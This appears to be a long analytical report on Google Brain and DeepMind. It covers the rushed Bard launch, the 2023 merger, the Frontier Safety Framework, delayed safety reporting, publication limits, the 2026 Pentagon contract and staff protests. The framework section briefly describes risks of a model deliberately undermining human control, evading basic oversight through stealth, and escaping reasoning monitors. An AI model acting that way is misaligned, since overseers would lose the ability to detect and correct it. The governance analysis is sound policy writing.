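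The dismissals probably did lasting damage to Brain. According to Gizmodo, Mitchell wrote in April 2023 that Brain had struggled to hire and keep researchers since the dismissals. As one of the people dismissed, she had a reason to think so, but a researcher who might have to criticise Google's models would have had to consider what had happened to her and Gebru.

### Code red and the launch of Bard

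OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Fortune (2023), the launch set off a "code red" at Google, an internal alarm about the threat to its search engine. Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* notes that Pichai later denied declaring one. Google's priorities still changed quickly. It announced Bard, a chatbot running on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in March.

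Sissie Hsiao, the Google executive in charge of the project, reportedly had 100 days to build a competitor. According to Quartz, she later told Wired that Google had wanted "quality over speed, but fast". It was difficult to have both, and Bard's first promotional video contained a factual error about a space telescope, the kind of mistake LaMDA's builders had described a year earlier.

Google asked employees to test Bard before the public launch, and many were alarmed. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. 9to5Google quotes a message in which an employee called Bard "worse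 than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

The more serious allegation concerned the formal review. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI ethics, overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. The New York Times reported the same month that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. It also reported that Gennai had changed their document to play down the risks. The Internet Patrol, retelling the Bloomberg report, adds that Google's managers told ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill new AI tools.

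Gennai disputed this. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the reviewers' document and added risks to it, and that the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she passed the analysis to senior leaders in research, product and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings to users. Google also said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

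Part of this reply is persuasive, since Bard did open with a waiting list and was labelled an experiment, and reviewers who advise against a launch can be wrong. But the reply also confirms that the reviewers had no veto and that leaders of the business were among those who decided. The testers' complaints don't rest only on anonymous sources either, since the LaMDA paper, which has named authors, had reported the same general weakness.

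Google's idea of caution seems to have changed as well. The Imagen paper thanked Kathy Meier-Hellstern for help with responsible AI practices on a model that Google then withheld. Slides apparently by her, from the 2023 workshop R2HCAI, describe responsible AI as "Speed in a risk-appropriate manner" within certain "hard lines". This goal isn't unreasonable for a company that has to release something, but it assumes the company will move fast.

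Google became quicker to release products but slower to publish research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Dean told staff at a meeting early in 2023 that they would share papers only after turning the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The account comes from two unnamed people who knew about the meeting. If their account is right, ChatGPT led Google to make both changes within about three months.

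### What the timing supports

Of the four claims set out earlier, the one about outside competition fits the evidence best. When Google announced Bard, Brain and DeepMind were still separate, with the same owner and the same reporting lines as a year before. Google didn't merge them until 20 April 2023, about a month after it opened Bard to the public. The "internal rivalry" that The Next Web describes between them was years old by then, so it can't explain a sudden change in early 2023.

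ChatGPT's success seems to explain the date of Bard's launch much better than the technology's readiness does. Bard ran on LaMDA, which Google had been demonstrating since 2021, and Google's own reviewers reportedly thought Bard still wasn't good enough. Google had been letting small groups try LaMDA since 2022, though, so some kind of launch was perhaps coming anyway.

The evidence partly supports the claim that a common owner restrains its labs. Google's executives kept LaMDA from the public for a long time, against the wishes of the people who built it. But they did so partly to protect Google's reputation and perhaps its search business, and there is little evidence that they had to restrain DeepMind, which seems to have been cautious by choice. The executives also stopped holding back releases once an outside competitor had a successful product, which is consistent with the race model.

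There is hardly any evidence that Brain or DeepMind cut corners to beat the other. In the best-documented case of Google overriding its reviewers, the launch of Bard, the competitor people mentioned was OpenAI. Rivalry between the labs may have caused smaller lapses that nobody reported, but seven withheld models are hard to reconcile with a dangerous internal race. The claim about whose norms prevail after a merger can't be tested on this period, although business leaders already had a say in the decision to launch Bard.

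A later episode suggests that this kind of pressure doesn't depend on having two labs in one company. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his own code red because Google's Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he promised in a memo that a new model would arrive within a week.

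## What happened to safety work when Brain and DeepMind merged?

Google merged Brain and DeepMind mainly to build better models faster, and moved its responsible AI teams into the merged lab a year later. Google DeepMind then wrote one set of safety rules for Google's most capable models. Neither lab had published such rules before. But in 2025 the merged lab released its best model without a safety report, and it reportedly made publishing harder for its researchers.

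### What the memos promised

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Pichai wrote that combining the labs would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). One priority was a series of multimodal models (ones that handle pictures or sound as well as text), which became Gemini.

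In his message to staff, which Google DeepMind published the same day, Hassabis also promised safety but was more specific about speed. He wanted "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. He named leaders for research and products, and announced a Scientific Board to oversee the lab's research progress and direction. He didn't name anyone to lead safety or give the new board a say in releases. These omissions may mean only that DeepMind's safety staff kept their jobs, since a short memo about changes needn't list what stays the same.

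DeepMind's managers got most of the senior research jobs. Hassabis ran the lab. Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's vice president of research, led the Scientific Board, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Brain, now reported to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins, who came from Google Research, took charge of products. Dean became Google's chief scientist and helped choose the board's members, but two unnamed people told Alba and Love that he would no longer oversee large teams.

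The labs had begun to work together before they merged. In February 2023 Alphabet said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the businesses it doesn't expect to pay off soon. In March the two labs were reportedly building a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4 together. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis later said one reason for the merger was that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two such efforts.

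### Where the safety teams went

DeepMind's internal reviewers and AGI safety researchers joined the merged lab. Google's other responsible AI work stayed in Google Research, the division where Gebru and Mitchell had led their team. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, took over that division from Dean.

For a year, some of the people who studied the harms of Google's models worked in a different division from the people building Gemini. This gave them some independence, but like NASA's outside safety regulators, they were further from the evidence and may have had to rely on the builders to tell them what mattered.

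The separation ended in April 2024. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also moved Research's remaining model-building teams there, so that Google would develop its large models in one place. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group, which was expanding its testing of AI. Pichai expected these changes to make accountability clearer and improve communication between the people who build models and those who put them into products.

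The move made sense because reviewers who see a model during training can ask for changes while they are still fairly easy to make. But it also put the reviewers under Hassabis, whose main task was to make Gemini competitive. How much independence they lost is debatable, because working in a separate division hadn't protected Gebru or Mitchell.

Pichai may also have been reacting to a product failure. Earlier in 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and he told staff this was "completely unacceptable" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround*). In his April memo, he promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But he introduced the whole reorganisation as a way to "work better and faster".

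Pichai ended the memo by warning staff that, although he wanted to preserve open discussion, Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Staff protests had led Google to dissolve its external advisory council in 2019, so he was discouraging one of the few informal checks that had ever worked there.

Reviews became lighter in at least one part of Google, though the evidence is about Search, not Google DeepMind. An employee told Kantrowitz that "Lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore". Kantrowitz found that Google made fewer embarrassing mistakes in 2025 than in 2024, when its products told people to eat rocks, so some of the missing reviews were probably unnecessary. But people notice a silly answer in Search within hours, and they may not notice that quickly when a model helps someone plan an attack.

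### Who can stop a release

One of Google DeepMind's two internal safety councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council, evaluates the lab's research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's chairs as Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility. The company calls the council "longstanding", so it presumably continues DeepMind's earlier review committee in some form.

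Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. The council studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Both councils therefore seem to be mainly advisory, though Legg and Ibrahim's advice must carry weight because of their senior positions in the company.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another body, the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves new models for release, while separate reviews cover the applications Google builds with them. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

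This is more formal than the process that allowed Bard's release, and the forum evidently has veto power, which DeepMind Health's reviewers lacked. But Google runs all of these bodies and can close any of them.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

A frontier safety framework names dangerous capability levels and the measures a company promises to take when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.0, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), explains the process most clearly.

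The lab first identifies how a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so, which it calls a critical capability level. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. For AI research, a model reaches the higher of two levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

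Staff then run "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to a critical level. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, which the lab sets low enough that a model should cross it before reaching that level. Testers also give the model extra tools and software, because a model tested without them could seem safer than the systems people later build with it. If progress speeds up, the lab may test more often or change the threshold.

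A model that crosses an alert threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes security and deployment measures. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They matter because a thief could remove any safeguards. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse and closing suspicious accounts.

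If the model has reached a critical level, the lab must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced the risk enough. The lab can release the model to outsiders only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that case. For models that could speed up AI research, the same rule applies before large-scale use inside Google. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by keeping a powerful model for its own staff.

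Approval to release a model depends partly on what competitors have done. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Suppose a model would make ten serious attacks possible if it were the only one of its kind, but only one more if a competitor's model were already available. Google DeepMind may then count one attack rather than ten when it assesses the release.

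That reasoning is sound for a single release, but the competitor can apply it to its own next model, and standards may drift towards those of the least careful company. Armstrong and colleagues' race model has the same weakness, because an outsider limits how cautious the leader can be. Google DeepMind accepts that it can't solve this alone, arguing that some protections help society only if all the leading developers adopt them. It recommends very strong security for models that can automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

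### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

| Version | Date | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Adds deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI deliberately undermines human control |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation; treats loss of control through two trial levels of stealth and awareness |
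| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks |

Google DeepMind (2024) called the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework exploratory and thought the models of the time could not yet pose the risks it covered. The company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. Version 2.0 included new procedures for models that people might misuse, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

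Version 3.0 added a level for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the lab had developed new tests for this (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). At the lower of two trial levels for loss of control, a model might be able to get around basic oversight, and the lab suggested automatically monitoring its written reasoning. At the higher level, monitoring might no longer catch the model, and the lab had no remedy yet and described finding one as future work.

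Some changes in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made the rules stricter. Version 3.0 listed its conditions for accepting a risk as examples, but version 3.1 drops the words "for example". Version 3.1 also turns the lower trial level for loss of control into a tracked level. Once a model reaches that level, the lab must periodically assess the risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. The new version also slightly raises the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model, to cover threats from insiders.

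Other changes gave Google more discretion. Version 3.1 has no separate equivalent of the higher trial level, and uses the levels for AI research to cover more severe cases. The lab may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it. A new one-paragraph section on governance describes Google's structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but doesn't name the body that approves releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only one Google published without a press release.

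### Was one framework a gain?

The framework closed a gap left by the labs' separation. The contract described by Hodson's source gave an Ethics Board authority over DeepMind's AGI but apparently not over Brain's. Since April 2024 Google has built its large models in one lab, so the same critical levels and tests apply whichever team had the idea.

It would be unfair to blame the separate labs for not writing a frontier AI safety policy. AI companies began to publish these policies only in September 2023, five months after the merger, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Google could probably have imposed a common framework on the two labs.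 Brain and DeepMind had already written similar rules for LaMDA and Sparrow, although nobody required them to.

The merger may also have removed a chance for Brain and DeepMind to check each other's safety cases. As separate labs, each could have used its own experts and would have had a motive to find the other's mistakes. There is no sign that they ever did this, so Google lost a potential safeguard more than a working one. After the merger, anyone outside the lab with comparable expertise was likely to work for another company or for a government.

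### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with the results of its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained on 3 April that this was an "experimental" release and that Google had already run safety tests. She said the company would publish the results when the model was ready for full production.

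This answer would have been reasonable if only a small group had been trying the model. But Google had already given it to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get the model into more hands "asap", as TIME reported. If the tests were finished, publishing a summary should not have taken long.

The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. The model showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but not enough for Google to consider it dangerous. The known failure was in disclosure, but nobody has shown that Google skipped its own tests.

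On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. They argued that Google had broken the promises it made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to treat any public release as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and name the outside organisations that test each model.

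Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's findings couldn't have influenced the decision to release it.

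PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of its promise to report publicly, by doing so late, and of explicitly violating another promise by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing. The second complaint is stronger because the promise to report set no deadline, which makes lateness hard to prove. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework doesn't set a deadline for publishing test results either, though it includes an aim to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

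Google was more open about safety testing with its next major model, Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, it published a report on how the model performed against the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and named several independent evaluators. UK parliamentarians had asked for much of this, though Google may have been planning it anyway.

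### Limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists at the lab. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes the delayed papers as those the company considered "strategic" or sensitive in generative AI. All these articles retell the same Financial Times story, so they amount to one source.

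An embargo on a new training method is mainly a commercial matter, and may even slow the AI race a little by giving competitors less to copy. Withholding evidence of a model's weaknesses bears more directly on safety, because outsiders need that evidence to judge whether the model is safe. Researchers said Google DeepMind had held back work that made its own models look weak, and also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google's managers had treated Gebru's paper similarly in 2020, but DeepMind was then still publishing freely on the harms of language models.

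Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI start-up Iris.ai, doubted that Google DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be too pessimistic, since the embargo reportedly covered generative AI, not biology. Her company also benefits from free research.

The publication rules may have made the lab less attractive to researchers. According to the data firm Zeki, in 2026 the lab was hiring about two senior researchers and engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve, and a quarter of those leaving went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the rules might be one reason. The decline coincided with the new rules, but the lab was also short of chips and its models were falling behind, so it's hard to know how much the rules contributed.

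### The merger, competition or more capable models?

Each of these changes could have come from the merger, from outside competition or from the growing abilities of the models. Timing helps to separate these causes, and so does checking whether companies that hadn't merged their labs made the same changes.

| Change | The merger | Outside competition | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI teams join the lab | Created the lab they joined | Made Google want faster decisions | Little sign of an effect |
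| One safety framework | Made it easier to cover all large models | Two other companies had adopted one first | Probably explain most of the revisions |
| Late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Little sign of an effect | Probably the main cause | A reason to report sooner |
| Publication limits | May have extended them to DeepMind's staff | Probably the main cause | A possible reason for some papers |

The late safety report has the least to do with the merger. OpenAI also published its safety report for Deep Research 22 days late, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI had not published one for Grok 4 when the parliamentarians wrote their letter. Neither company had merged two rival labs, but both had competitors releasing new models every few months. Google DeepMind also handled Gemini 3 better while it had the same basic structure.

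Limits on publication began before the merger as well. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reports that Dean told Google Research staff in February 2023 to hold back papers, after they had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. OpenAI was becoming more secretive too, but Sutskever gave a different reason. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that he told The Verge it was unwise to share research openly because AI would eventually become extremely powerful. That could justify withholding a dangerous method, but it's a poor reason to hide that a model performs badly.

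The merger may still have affected the extent of these pressures. Before 2023, DeepMind had no chatbot to protect, so it had little to lose by publishing its methods or criticising language models. Afterwards, its researchers worked for the lab that made Gemini, and a paper exposing Gemini's faults would reflect badly on their own employer's main product. A separate DeepMind might have become more secretive anyway, since OpenAI could read its papers as easily as Brain's, but it would have had less reason to hide Gemini's faults.

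Growth in model capabilities best explains the contents of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024, the company thought current models did not yet pose the risks the framework covers. Within a year, it reported that its models had become significantly better at hacking. The framework's later additions on stealth and large-scale internal use would have made little sense for pre-merger models such as LaMDA or Gopher.

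The merger only partly supports the claim that the norms of the unit closest to revenue prevail. DeepMind's leaders took over the combined lab, which kept DeepMind's review council and AGI safety team. However, DeepMind's researchers came under publication restrictions much like those Dean had announced at Google Research two months before the merger.

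## What became of DeepMind's separate commitments by 2026?

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. This commitment is the easiest of DeepMind's to trace, because Google published its own version in 2018, deleted it in 2025 and signed a contract for military use in April 2026. The contract lets the American military use Gemini, the merged lab's main model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Later in 2026 Google changed who runs the lab and moved about 90 of the staff who assess its models' risks to another division.

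### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help the military choose targets. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google's leaders defended the work at first, then decided not to renew the contract, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

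Google also published its AI Principles that year. The section "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out AI for weapons mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes this wording and adds that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the 2026 deal, so he is not a neutral source. He also warns that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations.

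The principles covered the whole company, so Brain now had a limit similar to the one DeepMind's founders had negotiated for their lab. But Google had written the principles alone and could change them without anyone else's agreement.

DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The pledge has no legal force, so a signatory that breaks it risks only damage to its reputation.

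| Commitment | Who made it | Who could change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale condition, 2014 | Google, to DeepMind's founders | Unknown; neither side published the contract | Unclear, since the military may now use Gemini |
| AI Principles, 2018 | Google | Google alone | Google removed the weapons and surveillance bans in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | DeepMind and individual signers | Each signer | Signers disagree about what it requires of them, if anything |
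| Contract clause, 2026 | Google and the Pentagon | Both together | Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses Gemini |

The sale condition became harder to apply after the 2023 merger. People from both labs built Gemini, so it isn't obvious which parts count as DeepMind's technology.

### How Google dropped the pledge

Some DeepMind staff thought Google was breaking its promises even before it rewrote them. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees, about one in twenty of the lab's staff, signed a letter asking the lab to end its contracts with military organisations, as TIME reported that August. One concern was Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing deal worth roughly $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon struck with the Israeli government in 2021. Google replied that Nimbus wasn't meant for weapons or intelligence work. Google's cloud division sold the lab's models, so DeepMind's managers had limited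 control over who used them.

On 4 February 2025 Google announced new AI Principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In an interview that Turner quotes, he said the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also thought working with governments would help Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

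Hassabis denied compromising. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so they can't talk themselves out of it later.

Turner's argument is stronger. Google may well have weighed benefits against harms all along, but in 2018 it also promised to refuse certain work regardless of the balance, and it later deleted that promise. Hassabis gives better reasons for changing the rule than for believing that Google hadn't changed it. A flat ban can block defensible work, and even Turner would let Google supply systems that shoot down missiles.

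Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, guessed that the company feared bad treatment from the Trump administration if it refused to make weapons, but he said he had no inside information. The announcement came about two weeks after Donald Trump took office, which fits his guess but doesn't confirm it.

### The Pentagon deal

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

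Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal extended a contract worth $200 million. Google hasn't published it, but Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) sets out the main terms, which The Information got from a person familiar with the matter:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
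- Both sides agree that the AI isn't meant for mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, and "should not be used" for either.
- Google gets no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Suppose the Pentagon wants Gemini to help select targets and its lawyers decide this is legal. Google could object that this goes against the second term, but the third would prevent it from stopping the work. If a safety filter made Gemini refuse, Google would have to help change the filter. Experts told Nolan that the second term imposes no enforceable obligation. "Lawful" also covers more than many people expect. American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which legal experts say could amount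 to mass surveillance.

The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a binding clause would have ruled out little that it wanted to do, though it may object to a supplier having any say over military operations.

Google's terms also appear weaker than OpenAI's. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google lacked. But he warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

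The wording of the 2018 principles alone might not have stopped this deal, because Google could have argued that injuring people isn't the principal purpose of a general-purpose model like Gemini. But under those rules, employees could have asked how Google would know that nobody was using Gemini in a weapon, and on a classified network Google would have had no good answer. Without the rules, the deal broke no written ban.

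### Google's reasons

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the deal in a memo the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days, and that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, he also argued in the memo that governments could already get open-source AI and run it on their own systems, and that Google was acting in line with other major labs.

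If the Pentagon already has OpenAI's models, giving it Gemini may add little danger. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows similar reasoning about releases. Both arguments have the same weakness, because each company that goes ahead makes it easier for the next to justify doing the same. Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab could still decline, but the punishment it received gave Google a strong commercial reason to sign.

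A Google spokesperson also described the deal as "API access" to commercial models on standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the supplier can usually scan those requests for misuse. Turner thinks the description is misleading, because Google probably runs Gemini on machines inside the military's isolated network, where it can't see the requests. He is guessing about the set-up, but the employees who protested also argued, in a letter to Pichai, that "trust us" was the only safeguard on isolated networks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

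Isolation also creates a safety problem, whatever the military intends. Google DeepMind has proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning as one defence against deception by the model. Turner argues that this defence disappears when Google can't read the reasoning and the military has nobody trained to read it. The military could develop that expertise, but it would be taking over a safeguard that Google designed for its own staff to operate. Google could therefore meet its own safety standards for ordinary customers while supplying the same model to a setting where those standards don't work.

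Google did refuse some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its proposal had succeeded. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg referred to an internal ethics review. The review evidently had some power over a project plainly about weapons. Under a contract for any lawful use, though, Google won't see individual projects, so a similar review would have nothing to assess.

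### The staff protests

For two months, employees tried to prevent the deal. In February, Turner organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop it. Turner counts about 250 signatures, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* says only that there were more than 100. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Some Pentagon officials then worried that Google might agree to a deal and later back out, as it had over Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

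The Maven protest therefore still had an effect eight years later. It may not have been the one staff wanted, because a supplier known for backing out has more reason to offer generous terms.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a panel of seven senior staff to review military contracts. Google's chief scientist would choose the members. The panel would only give advice, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any decision by executives to overrule it. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment.

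The proposal called for little power but a lot of information, roughly the opposite of the ethics board DeepMind's founders had wanted. Its obvious weakness was that everything depended on the chief scientist. Turner expected Dean to hold that role, but Dean left Google four months later, and a successor might have filled the panel with less critical people.

On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to refuse classified military work. Counts of the signatures range from more than 560 to more than 600. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatories, including senior DeepMind researchers and more than 20 directors and vice presidents. An anonymous researcher told Nolan that the number had reached about a thousand by early May.

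A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon. Google then signed the contract without announcing it internally, and employees learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

Turner resigned in June after more than two years on the lab's safety team. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) says that multiple employees have publicly cited the deal as their reason for resigning. Either way, the departures were few for a company of Google's size.

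Employees had less leverage than in 2018 for several reasons. Layoffs had made people more nervous about their jobs, and Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff used to organise, according to Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven. Google could also point to competitors that had signed similar deals, and many employees didn't know about this deal.

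The protests may still have hurt Google. Some people at the company told Axios that low morale was partly why Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Staff were also unhappy about other things, including long stretches of 60-hour weeks, so it's hard to say how much the Pentagon deal contributed.

### The London union

In May 2026, London DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition from Google. The CWU and Unite, another union, then asked Google to recognise them. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, the CWU traces the campaign to Google's removal of the weapons pledge the year before and says the campaign covers more than 1,000 workers.

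Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". That statement and the 98 percent vote can both be true, because the vote was held among union members rather than all of DeepMind's employees. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's workplace conciliation service. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can grant recognition without the employer's consent. A person familiar with the talks told Nolan that by August the two sides disagreed about which staff the unions should represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

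Even if the unions win recognition, staff might not gain much say over military contracts. *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Recognition could still protect people who criticise the company and give them a way to organise that Google can't close as easily as a mailing list.

### The August reorganisation

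On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, research on frontier AI, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

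Dean's departure to start a company with three colleagues became public the same day. Google said the two changes weren't connected, but together they took day-to-day authority over Google's models away from the two executives Turner had thought most likely to resist the Pentagon deal.

Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. He wanted time to "focus on the big picture" because he believed AGI was close. He also wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while", so the announcement partly made an existing arrangement official. That arrangement was fairly recent. After Google's image generator failed in 2024, Hassabis had demanded more control and got it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*.

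One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the change had upset many people because they were "losing some of the separation from Alphabet and identity as DeepMind". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and denied that power was moving from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

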